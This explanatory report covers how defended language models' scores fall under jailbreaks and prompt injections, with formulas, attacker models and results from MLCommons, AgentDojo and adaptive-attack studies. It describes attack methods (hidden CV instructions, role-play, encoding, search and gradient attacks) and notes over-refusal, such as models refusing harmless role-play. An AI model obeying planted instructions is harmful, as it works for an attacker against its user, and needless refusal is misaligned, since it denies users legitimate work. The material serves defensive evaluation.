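# How far a defended language model's score falls under attack, and what the fall says about its reliability

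## Defended models and the two scores being compared

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to written input and, when connected to tools, takes actions such as sending an email or paying a bill. Developers try to prevent misuse by training the model to refuse certain requests, adding protective instructions to its input, screening its input and output, or restricting what it can do. A *defended model* is a language model together with whatever its developers have added to make it resist attack. Testers score such a model twice on the same requests and by the same standard, first before any attack (the *baseline score*) and then under attack (the *post-attack score*). The *drop* is the baseline score minus the post-attack score, in percentage points.

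The size of the drop depends heavily on the attack. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama model with extra training to ignore instructions that an attacker has planted in documents or web pages. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model does simulated banking, travel and office tasks while some of the files and messages it reads contain planted instructions. The attacker got what they wanted in 1.9% of attacked cases, a figure called the attack success rate. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked the same defence on the same benchmark with a search program that repeatedly rewrote the planted text based on the model's responses, and their attack success rate was 96%.

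The 1.9% comes from *static attacks*, which testers choose in advance and run unchanged against every defence. The 96% comes from an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker develops against the specific defence being tested. To interpret such a pair of numbers, a reader needs to know the attacker's goal, the type of defence, how much the attacker could see, and which two results are being compared.

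### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A *jailbreak* is user input meant to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden. Suppose a school builds a homework tutor on a language model and instructs it never to give finished answers. A pupil who gets the answers by pretending to be a teacher checking the mark scheme has jailbroken the tutor. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the developer usually wants the model to refuse.

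In a *prompt injection*, an attacker other than the user hides instructions in material the model will read on the user's behalf. David C gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has put hidden text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This can work because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's hidden line as one run of text and predicts what should come next. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by making the software enforce the boundary between commands and data, but David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix.

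Jailbreaks and prompt injections need different scoring. A model that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks, but when a CV contains a planted instruction, the recruiter still needs the CV scored. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a defence against prompt injection as successful only if the model ignores the planted instruction, finishes the user's task, and works about as well as before when there is no attack.

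Usage of the terms varies. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), compiled for the US standards institute NIST, applies "prompt injection" to any attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted input with a trusted party's instructions, including attacks typed in by the user. It reserves "indirect prompt injection" for planted attacks. Research on *agents*, models that carry out tasks through tools, mostly studies planted attacks but often omits the word "indirect", so it is worth checking which meaning a published score uses.

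### Kinds of defence

A *prompt-based defence* adds protective wording or formatting to the model's input without changing the model. One version marks where outside text begins and ends, and another repeats the user's request after the outside text.

A *training-based defence* changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. To make Meta-SecAlign, Chen and colleagues inserted stray instructions into ordinary documents and trained the model to prefer answers that ignored those instructions over answers that obeyed them.

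A *filter* is a separate classifier that checks inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Some detectors use a secret code word instead of a learned pattern. They prompt a model to repeat the word while it reads the suspect text, and treat a failure to repeat it as a sign of tampering.

*Limits on actions* constrain what the model can do, regardless of what it has read. For example, the surrounding software might allow only tool calls that follow from the user's original request. David C argues that designers should concentrate on these limits because anyone who can fool a model with access to a tool effectively has access to that tool too.

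Many real systems combine these defences, and papers label them differently. Chen and colleagues use "system-level" for filters, protective prompts and action limits alike, and contrast all of them with training. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive attacks, uses the same phrase mainly for action limits and splits training-based defences between that group and the prompt-based one. A claim that "system-level defences hold up" can therefore mean quite different things depending on whose categories are used.

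### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with full access to the weights, often called *white-box* access, can calculate how each small change to the input would shift the output, and use this to work towards a successful attack. An attacker with access to output probabilities cannot look inside the model but sees how likely it was to produce each possible next word. This shows which failed attempts came close to working, which helps guide the search for a successful one. An attacker with access to answers sees only the final text or action, roughly like someone using a public chatbot. The last two levels are both called *black-box*, and Vassilev and colleagues use *grey-box* for mixtures, such as when an attacker knows a model's design but not its weights.

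An attacker's access to the model is separate from their knowledge of the defence, so a results table that says only "black-box" doesn't show how much the attacker knew about the defence. He et al. assume an attacker who knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials, but can only observe the model's behaviour. Ma et al. assume an attacker who does not know which defence is installed and whose only feedback is whether a planted instruction worked. Knowledge of the defence can affect the results. For example, the detector MELON repeats the model's work with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and raises an alarm if the same actions recur. Nasr et al. beat it in 76% of cases without using any knowledge of how it works, and in 95% with full knowledge.

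An adaptive attack does not require access to the model's weights. The attack program in *AutoDojo* gets past several defences that had stopped the static attack, using six rounds of revision for each planted instruction and only success counts as feedback.

### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

Published results on defended models rest on four different comparisons, and a single paper may report several of them side by side.

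| Comparison | What changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests against attacked requests | The attack is added; the model stays the same | How much of the model's good behaviour survives the attack? |
| Static attack against adaptive attack | The attacker's method; the defended model stays the same | How much of the apparent protection depended on the attacker not adapting? |
| Undefended model against defended model | The defence; the attack stays the same | How much protection does the defence itself add? |
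| Task performance without and with an attack | The attack is added; the measure is the user's own task | Does the model still do its job while someone is attacking it? |

The drop is a model's score on plain requests minus its score on the same requests under attack. If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests put plainly, and 60 of the same 100 when each is wrapped in a jailbreak, the drop is 35 points. This comparison suits jailbreaks because the tester can make the same harmful request without the attack. In prompt injection, removing the planted instruction leaves the model with nothing to resist, so testers mostly use attack success rates and task performance instead.

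The *static-to-adaptive gap* is the rise in attack success rate when adaptive attacks replace static ones. It is about 94 percentage points for Meta-SecAlign, but it is often smaller, particularly when the attacker has limited resources. When Ma and colleagues tested agents protected by a filter called PIGuard, static attacks had a 0.0% success rate on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their adaptive attack succeeded in 28.0% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and only 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

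Something besides the attack can easily vary between the two scores. He and colleagues took the highest attack success rate against each defence they tried on one small model. They report that the average of these rates rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. But they measured the static figure on 420 cases and the adaptive figure on only 40, drawn from what they call a "vulnerable subset", because running every adaptive attack on every case would have taken too many resources. If those 40 cases were easier targets, some of the 20-point gap comes from the choice of cases.

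An adaptive attack that does worse than the static one is also worth checking, because an attacker who can adapt could simply reuse the static attack. Ma and colleagues report a few such results because their rules require each new attack to differ from the ones the search started with.

Comparing the defended model with an undefended one puts a low attack success rate in perspective. Meta-SecAlign's rate was 1.9% on a static test where the undefended Llama model's was 14.7%. The defence therefore lowered the rate by about 13 points, which is less protection than the 1.9% alone might suggest. In a more extreme case, Ma and colleagues found that the static attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no added defence, so even a filter that did nothing would appear highly effective if tested on that model with that attack.

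Task performance matters because a model that does no work is very hard to hijack. While developing Meta-SecAlign, Chen and colleagues trained a variant on documents where the planted instruction always came at the end. The model learned the shortcut of ignoring the last instruction, which in AgentDojo was often the user's request. Its attack success rate was 0%, but it completed only 15.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model.

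The broken version's task performance barely fell under attack, from 15.5% to 14.9%. The final version, trained with the planted instructions in varying positions, fell from 84.5% to 79.5%. Ranking the two by how little they lost under attack would put the broken version first. A report of the loss therefore also needs the model's score without an attack and the undefended model's scores, which were 59.8% without an attack and 43.4% with one.

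### Why security researchers distrust fixed attacks

Researchers distrust static scores because of a decade of work on image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. In 2013 two research groups independently showed that an attacker could make such a program mislabel a picture by changing its pixels slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. They soon proposed defences, but later attacks defeated most of them.

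In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference, whose developers all claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access. The standard attack followed the *gradient*, a calculation of which pixel changes would push the classifier furthest towards a mistake. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, for instance by adding a random step or an operation for which no gradient can be calculated. Images that would fool the classifier still existed, but the attack could no longer find them. Using approximate gradients and other workarounds, Athalye and colleagues broke six of these defences completely and one partially. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven.

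One defence partly worked. It trained the classifier on adversarial examples generated afresh throughout training, and the classifier kept 47% accuracy under attack on a dataset where an undefended network classifies about 95% of unaltered images correctly. The new attacks did not disprove the developers' claims about this defence.

Researchers then started testing with adaptive attacks, and the share of new defences evaluated this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Even so, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, almost all of which had gone through some adaptive testing. A common fault was that developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without reworking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot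 be automated" and need tailoring by hand each time.

Something similar happened with Meta-SecAlign. Chen and colleagues tested it with both static attacks and GCG, an existing gradient-guided attack, and found it more robust to GCG than its predecessor. The 96% came from a different search. Automated adaptive tests such as *AutoDojo* are cheap and repeatable, but this history suggests reading their results as a minimum for what a determined attacker could do.

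Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. That is even harder to show for language models than for image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that image researchers could at least limit the attacker to a fixed amount of change per pixel and count wrong labels. An attacker can send a language model any text, and whether the reply is harmful is partly a matter of opinion. Automated attacks on image classifiers were also better than anything people could devise by hand, while skilled humans still found attacks on language models that automated methods missed.

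Static tests remain a reasonable way to study an attacker who writes one piece of text and leaves it for any model that reads it. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training-based defence against prompt injection, claims robustness against that attacker only. Its developers also tried an adaptive attack program, but the program never received a signal it could learn from. They did not count those runs in the defence's favour, because a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

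## Calculating the drop from a common baseline

A drop is informative only if the attack is the one thing that changed between the two scores. The tester therefore holds constant the system, the requests and the *grader*, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. For the system, this means recording the exact model version, its standing instructions, any filters, and the settings that control how random its answers are. The tester sends each request without the attack, in a new conversation, and grades the answer, then repeats the process with the attack applied. Finally, the tester compares the two grades for each request, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals.

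It is easy to compare scores from two different graders by mistake, because the baseline score may come from a published safety leaderboard that used its own grader. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak test for MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, built on its existing safety benchmark, AILuminate. Goel and colleagues could not use the existing leaderboard scores as a baseline because the existing grader was designed for a setting where most answers are safe, and parts of it could not process some of the longer attacks. They built a new grader and scored the plain requests again with it. They also gave the grader the original request alongside each attacked answer, which made its judgements more accurate.

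### Formulas

Let *B* be the baseline score and *P* the post-attack score, both as percentages. In a jailbreak test, each is the share of answers that the grader judged safe. Goel and colleagues call the drop the *Resilience Gap*:

Resilience Gap = *B* − *P*

A positive gap means the model gave more unsafe answers under attack, and a negative gap means it gave fewer.

The *attack success rate* has more than one definition. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, use this one:

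Attack success rate = unsafe answers under attack ÷ all graded answers under attack

That equals 100% − *P*, so it includes requests the model would have answered unsafely anyway. A stricter version counts only the failures that the attack could have caused:

Newly unsafe answers ÷ answers that were safe at baseline

The model in the earlier example refuses 95 of 100 plain requests and 60 under attack. Its attack success rate is 40% by the broad definition. By the strict definition it is 35 out of 95, or 37%, provided the five plain requests it failed to refuse are among the 40 it failed to refuse under attack.

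*Accuracy under attack* is the share of all test items that a model gets right while someone is attacking it. For tasks with a correct answer, it is the same as *P*, and it must be reported with the baseline *B* to show how far the score fell. The image classifier that kept 47% accuracy in Athalye and colleagues' tests had lost about half its accuracy, but a classifier that started at 50% would have lost only 3 percentage points.

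An older measure expresses the loss as a share of the starting score. In *PromptRobust* (2023), Zhu, Wang and colleagues altered the instructions for ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, by adding typing errors, synonyms or irrelevant sentences. They defined a Performance Drop Rate:

Performance Drop Rate = (*B* − *P*) ÷ *B*

A fall from 90% to 45% and a fall from 60% to 30% both give a rate of 50%. Zhu and colleagues wanted this because their models and tasks had very different starting scores. The models they tested are long out of date, but the formula is still useful.

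AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has three measures for prompt injection:

Benign utility = user tasks completed without an attack ÷ all user tasks

Utility under attack = attacked cases where the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker ÷ all attacked cases

Targeted attack success rate = attacked cases where the attacker's goal is met ÷ all attacked cases

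Meta-SecAlign's fall from 84.5% to 79.5% is the difference between its benign utility and its utility under attack, which have different denominators. AgentDojo's first release had 97 user tasks but 629 attacked cases, because it paired each task with several attacker goals. A task paired with nine goals counts nine times in utility under attack but once in benign utility. If such tasks are harder than the others, utility falls even when the attacks have no effect. A tester can avoid this by giving each task the same weight in both scores.

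### The MLCommons results

MLCommons released a draft of its jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, in October 2025. Goel and colleagues took 1,200 requests from AILuminate's public set, covering twelve kinds of harm such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations. A program turned each request into several attacked versions. Some put the request inside a story or role-play, while others disguised it through encoding or translation. The program applied every attack method to every request, so no method was tested only on easy ones.

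Goel and colleagues chose the 39 models from the top 100 with downloadable weights on a public leaderboard. They wanted to test as many as possible, so they skipped any that failed to run. The averages therefore describe a convenience sample of open models from 2025. The researchers did not name the models or publish the attacks.

On average, 79.89% of answers were safe before the attacks and 60.07% under attack, and all 39 models scored lower. The fall was largest for hate, from 88.90% to 63.19%, and smallest for sexual content, where the models started at only 59.28% and fell to 52.87%. A smaller trial that used only two attack methods on five models that accept images had a larger average fall, from 83.25% to 57.98%, though one of the five scored better under attack.

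Goel and colleagues also converted the scores to five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Under attack, 29 of the 39 models fell by one grade and six fell by two. Three had been graded Very Good at baseline, but none was graded above Good under attack.

Every grade except Excellent depends on how a model's rate of unsafe answers compares with a reference model's. MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, gives the range for Good as 7.7% to 23.1% unsafe answers, which implies a reference rate of about 15.4%. A model that went from 8% to 23% unsafe would stay at Good, while one that went from 22% to 24% would drop to Fair. So the count of 35 is evidence that the fall was widespread, but only the scores show how large it was.

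In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) published a later version, 0.7, which contains a classification of attacks and a testing method but no model scores. Version 1.0 followed in October 2026. Maple and colleagues tested eight named open-weight models on 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven harms, and reported results for eleven attacks. They counted an answer as unsafe if it treated the harmful act as acceptable or gave practical help with it. For privacy and sexual content, they counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave practical help.

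| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers before attack | 79.89% | 88.92% |
| Safe answers under attack | 60.07% | 81.35% |
| Drop | 19.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Share of safe answers lost | 24.8% | 8.5% |
| Unsafe answers multiplied by | 1.99 | 1.68 |

Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller drop as a year's progress, because the models, requests, attacks and grader all changed. The average also hides a difference between smaller and larger models. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had a mean drop of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 result. Given the overall average, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of the eight models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than before it.

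The choice of requests affects the baseline too. Maple and colleagues first ran about 12,000 requests past twelve models and kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely. From these they took the 75 per harm with the most safe answers, and two reviewers picked the final 24. Most models refuse these requests when asked plainly, so an attack has room to increase the number of unsafe answers. Because the requests were selected this way, the 11.08% of unsafe answers at baseline doesn't measure how often the eight models fail on harmful requests in general.

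### Points, shares and multiples

In the version 0.5 result, the models' share of safe answers fell by about 20 percentage points. The same change can be described as a loss of about 25% of their safe answers, or as a near doubling of their unsafe answers, from 20.11% to 39.93%. Goel and colleagues write the loss as "19.81%", which a reader could easily mistake for a share of the starting score. MLCommons is clearer in its published answers to common questions, where it describes a fall from 80% to 60% as a gap of 20 percentage points.

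For a single model the choice is mostly a matter of presentation. When models start from different baselines, it can change which one looks best. Here are three invented models:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 99% | 90% | 40% |
| Post-attack score | 88% | 82% | 34% |
| Drop | 11 points | 8 points | 6 points |
| Share of safe answers lost | 11.1% | 8.9% | 15.0% |
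| Unsafe answers multiplied by | 12 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Model A is the safest under attack, B loses the smallest share of its safe answers, and C has the smallest drop. C also has the smallest increase in unsafe answers, mainly because it already gave so many before the attack. A is the best choice for someone who wants the fewest unsafe answers under attack, even though it has the largest drop of the three.

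The ranking of real models can also depend on whether the change is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The technology company Cisco compared attacks made in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.4 had the larger increase as a ratio, about ninefold compared with fourfold, but Gemini 3 Pro had the larger increase in percentage points, 55 compared with 22. Cisco used attacks in both conditions, so these figures measure the effect of changing the attack, not a drop from a plain baseline.

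When the baseline is nearly perfect, a small change in it can also change the multiple a lot. In version 1.0, unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, almost elevenfold. Eight models answered 24 requests each, so 1.56% is three unsafe answers out of 192. One more unsafe answer at baseline would have cut the multiple to eight but reduced the drop by only half a percentage point.

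The simplest safeguard is to publish *B* and *P* together, from which a reader can calculate any of these measures.

### Combining several attacks

Most tests use several attacks, and the tester has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a model answers all 100 plain requests in a test safely. A role-play attack then gets unsafe answers to 30 of them, an encoding attack to 10 and a translation attack to 5. The encoding attack succeeds on six requests where role-play failed, and the translation attack succeeds on two where both of the others failed.

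The average attack success rate is 15%, and the most successful single attack has a rate of 30%. At least one attack works on each of 38 of the 100 requests, so the rate is 38% if a request counts as broken when any attack succeeds. The drop calculated from the same answers is therefore 15, 30 or 38 points, depending on which rate is used.

Each figure fits a different attacker. The average applies to someone who picks one of the three methods at random. The worst single attack applies to someone who knows which method works best on this model and always uses it. Success by any attack applies to someone who tries all three on each request and can recognise a useful answer. A determined person with a particular aim is probably closest to this third attacker.

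MLCommons uses the average, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that weak attacks dilute it. If the tester in the example adds a fourth attack that never works, the average falls from 15% to about 11%, even though the model is no safer. The other two figures stay the same. In version 0.5, the least effective attack had a negligible effect overall but counted as much as the strongest.

Results also varied widely by attack type in version 1.0. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while encoding attacks, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small alterations to the text produced them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Measured from the baseline unsafe rate of 11.08%, the score drops about 25 points under role-play and template attacks and one to four points under the others. The overall drop of 7.57 points therefore depends heavily on how many attacks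 of each type were included.

When a request counts as unsafe if any of several attacks succeeds, the baseline should allow the same number of attempts. A model whose answers vary at random may refuse a plain request at first and answer it on the third try. If the attacker gets three attempts and the baseline gets one, some of the difference comes from the extra attempts. The tester should therefore send each plain request three times and count it as unsafe if any answer is unsafe.

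### Movement in both directions

A net drop can also be small because two large movements partly cancel out. In the following invented test, a model receives 100 requests plainly and then under one attack:

| | Safe under attack | Unsafe under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe when asked plainly | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Unsafe when asked plainly | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The score on 100 requests falls 10 points under attack, from 80% to 70%, but 40 answers change. Of the 80 answers that were safe before the attack, 25 (31%) become unsafe, and 15 of the 20 unsafe answers become safe. Another model's score might also fall from 80% to 70% because 10 of its 80 safe answers (12.5%) become unsafe and none of its unsafe answers become safe.

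Looking only at the drop underestimates the first model's risk, because an attacker can try both the plain and attacked versions of each request. An attacker who does this gets an unsafe answer to 45 of the 100 requests from the first model and 30 from the second.

An attack might make an answer score as safer for several reasons. The model may fail to decode a disguised request and reply with something harmless. It may recognise the disguise as a known trick and therefore refuse. Or the grader may miss the harm in an encoded answer. Maple and colleagues list these three as possible explanations for the negative drops in version 1.0, but their results cannot separate them. Only the second is a sign of resistance, and even then the model may be reacting to the form of the attack rather than the harmful request inside it.

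Such movement is common. In version 0.5, for every attack method except the most effective one, at least one model gave more safe answers under attack than without it. Goel and colleagues suggest that a lot of movement in both directions means a model's ordinary safety and its resistance to attack are largely independent. Some of the movement will also be chance, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. Repeating the requests without an attack would show roughly how much.

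### False refusals

A model that refuses everything has a baseline score of 100%, a post-attack score of 100% and a drop of zero. A model that complies with every harmful request also has a drop of zero, having no safe answers to lose. The two scores together rule out the second model, but they cannot expose the first. For that, the tester needs harmless requests and a further measure:

False refusal rate = harmless requests refused ⁠÷ all harmless requests

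The harmless requests should be close to the harmful ones in subject. If the harmless questions are about cookery, a model that blocks every mention of poison will pass the test, even though it would refuse to tell a parent which houseplants are poisonous to a toddler.

Applying the attack's wrapping to harmless requests also helps. Maple and colleagues expect developers to train models to refuse anything that resembles a known jailbreak. They think this could do little harm to legitimate users, but they may test separately for such refusals in future. Their view seems right for strange strings of symbols, but role-play and translation are ordinary uses of a language model. If a model refuses to play a pirate in a children's story because role-play is a common jailbreak, its training has kept the drop low but made the model noticeably less useful.

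The Artificial Analysis Safety Index builds this trade-off into its score. *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduces the index as a combination of five tests. One of them checks whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. The score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, with more weight on refusals. The harms have no legitimate use, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction, which avoids arguments about where refusal is appropriate.

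With a combined score, a model can no longer rank first by refusing everything, but readers can't tell whether it lost marks by giving in to attacks or by refusing harmless users. Measuring a drop still requires the separate rates, with and without the attack.

### Hosted products and bare weights

The index also compares closed models with open-weight ones, and that comparison needs care. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include filters and other protections, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without any safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave the filter out, whereas a user of a hosted service has to get past whatever the company has installed.

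Comparing a hosted product's drop with the drop of another model's bare weights is not a fair comparison of the models themselves. Suppose a company's bare model gives safe answers to 90 of 100 plain requests and to 55 of 100 under attack, a drop of 35 points. The company then adds a filter to its hosted product. The filter blocks 7 of the 10 unsafe answers to plain requests and 35 of the 45 under attack, so the product scores 97% on plain requests and 90% under attack, a drop of 7 points. If a rival's bare weights drop by 20 points, the hosted product looks far more robust, even though the model inside it resists attack less well than the rival's.

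MLCommons avoided mixing bare models with protected systems in version 1.0 by testing only open-weight models. Maple and colleagues also had practical reasons for this choice, because it let them keep their requests private and some companies' terms may forbid this kind of testing. They expect systems with added protections to do better than bare models, but these results don't compare them.

A hospital choosing between a hosted chatbot and an open model that it would run behind its own filter would need to score the open model with that filter in place, using the same requests, attacks and grader as for the hosted product. Neither kind of test provides this comparison.

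## Choosing the attacks and the number of attempts

A post-attack score measures how a model did against one particular attacker, as Meta-SecAlign's two very different results showed. The tester defines that attacker, mainly by choosing where the attacks come from and how many attempts to allow.

### Where the attacks come from

Static attacks are the easiest to run. The tester collects a set of attacks, sends each one to the model, grades the answers, and can reuse the set on each new version. A pass means the model resists those attacks, but if they are public, that may be only because the developer has seen them too. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expected companies to have patched the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, so they rewrote the underlying techniques instead of copying published prompts. A failure is more informative than a pass because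 it means someone with no special skill could succeed by pasting in an old attack.

Static attacks, which don't adapt to the target, can still be effective. Timm and colleagues combined 67 techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran the same attacks against every model. Hundreds of them reliably broke two of the four leading models tested in July 2026.

In a transferred attack, the attacker develops the attack on one model and then tries it on another. This suits someone who can't practise on the real target, perhaps because the company would notice and close the account. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how often this works. They saved 62 successful sequences of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then replayed each sequence three times against each model. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the original target and 12% of the time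 against the other two models.

The transfer rate averaged 12%, but it varied greatly with direction. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while those that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. So resisting transferred attacks is weak evidence of security unless the tester knows that attacks from that source usually transfer. It also helps to replay the attacks against their original target. A third of those replays failed, so some failures to transfer are just ordinary variation in a model's answers.

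*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), by Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, reports an even lower rate of transfer between models. Of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen model, 7% worked when replayed once against a Llama model with the same defence.

In an automated adaptive attack, a program, usually another language model, repeatedly writes an attack, sends it to the defended model, and revises it using the reply or a score. The number of queries depends on the method. GCG, the gradient-guided attack that Chen and colleagues tried on Meta-SecAlign, normally makes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to produce a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Searches that rewrite whole sentences can need far fewer. The one that Nasr and colleagues ran against undefended models needed a median of 13 queries to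 break a scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 on GPT-5 Mini, counting only the scenarios it broke.

A defended model may withstand an automated attacker only because the attacker is weak. Jain and colleagues used the same three models as attackers and as defenders. Against the same defenders on the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 16.8% of its attacks and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. Such differences arise partly because a model trained to be safe may refuse to write attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues chose an older Mistral model as their attacker partly because it refused less often. Using several attackers helps, since the three in Jain and colleagues' test together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though they made three times as many attacks.

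Skilled people are harder to hire and standardise, but they can add a great deal. Timm and colleagues asked one experienced *red-teamer*, a person who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, to choose 500 combinations of techniques from the study's set. A program chose another 1,000 at random. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations worked reliably in at least one area of harm, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to either model.

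How much a pass against human attackers shows depends on their skill, time and motivation. Withstanding two colleagues who gave up after an hour is weaker evidence than withstanding a long automated search. The best automated attackers may also now be better than people. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of safety research, reports that OpenAI's attacking model GPT-Red, trained through self-play, succeeded more often than human red-teamers.

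### Twelve defences and a public contest

The best-known comparison of static and adaptive attackers is the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues. They tried to break twelve published defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks used gradient-guided changes to the text, reinforcement learning, search, and human attackers.

In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacking model made five attempts per session and saw the reply and a score after each. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each case and updated the attacking model's weights to favour what had worked. The search attack kept a pool of promising attacks, asked a language model to write variations on them, and kept the variations that scored best. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

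The human attacks came from an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. In each challenge, participants got a simulated office task from AgentDojo and a harmful action to make the agent perform. They wrote a planted instruction, watched the agent work, and revised the instruction if the attack failed. Shorter successful attacks scored higher, so participants had a reason to keep experimenting after their first success.

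The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work on each of the twelve defences. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences and 71% for the most resistant. The researchers checked the successes by hand to make sure the scoring program had not counted failed attacks as successes.

This is strong evidence that the developers' original tests were too easy. The results can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed from one defence to another. The researchers also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because these would make the attacker's goal impossible in most of the chosen scenarios.

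People and the search attack both tried 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each scenario, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. But the human result combines attempts by up to several hundred people, while the search ran only once and might have succeeded more often if the researchers had restarted it several times. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison is therefore better evidence that having many different attackers helps than that a typical person outperforms the search.

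A low success rate per attempt can make a vulnerable model look nearly secure. In one challenge, only about 0.2% of the submissions against an undefended GPT-5 Mini worked, but enough people tried that somebody got through.

### Whether to limit the attacker's budget

Nasr and colleagues argue that a test of a defence should not limit the attacker's computing budget. They wanted to know whether each defence works, and the result of a test that stops early depends partly on when the tester gave up. Security researchers have long assumed that an attacker knows a system's design and has ample resources. Some systems withstand such an attacker, including modern encryption, which can be broken in principle but only with more computing than anyone can assemble. A defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day has no comparable protection, and that much computing will probably cost less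 next year.

Real attackers, however, are limited in how often they can try and what they can see. A job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV probably gets one try per application and never sees the model's response. A tester who spends a week of computing on that system will learn that it can be broken, which was already likely, but not whether candidates will manage it. Repeated attempts also attract attention. A company that notices hundreds of strange requests can suspend the account, and a defence that turns a ten-minute attack into a day's work gives the company more time to notice.

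The strength of this objection depends on whether attackers can share what they find. If an attack works only once, on one system, every attacker has to find their own. But when an attack works on many requests and someone posts it online, others can use it without repeating the search. The relevant level of effort is then that of the most determined person who might publish an attack, and few testers are likely to match it.

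Whether to limit the number of attempts depends on the claim being tested. A developer who says that a defence is robust should let the attacker continue until the attacks stop improving. A developer who says only that the defence makes attacks take more effort can set a limit, as long as it is reported beside the result. One test can serve both purposes if the tester records the attempt on which each success occurred. Readers can then use a single run of 100 attempts to see what an attacker limited to five, 20 or 50 would have achieved.

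### Tests that change only the attacker

The study by Bayoumi and colleagues is useful because it uses the same models, defences, requests and grader in its static and adaptive tests. They used two small open-weight models and 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. In the static test, they sent each request once. In the adaptive test, the Mistral model made up to ten attempts at each request, and after each failure it received the reply and the grader's verdict.

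They ran both tests on each model without a defence and with each of three defences. The *self-reminder* follows the user's message with an instruction to decline harmful requests. *Spotlighting* puts markers around the message and instructs the model to treat everything between them as data. The *layered* defence uses both, then has the same model reread its answer in a fresh context and replace it with a refusal if it looks harmful. The table shows the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded.

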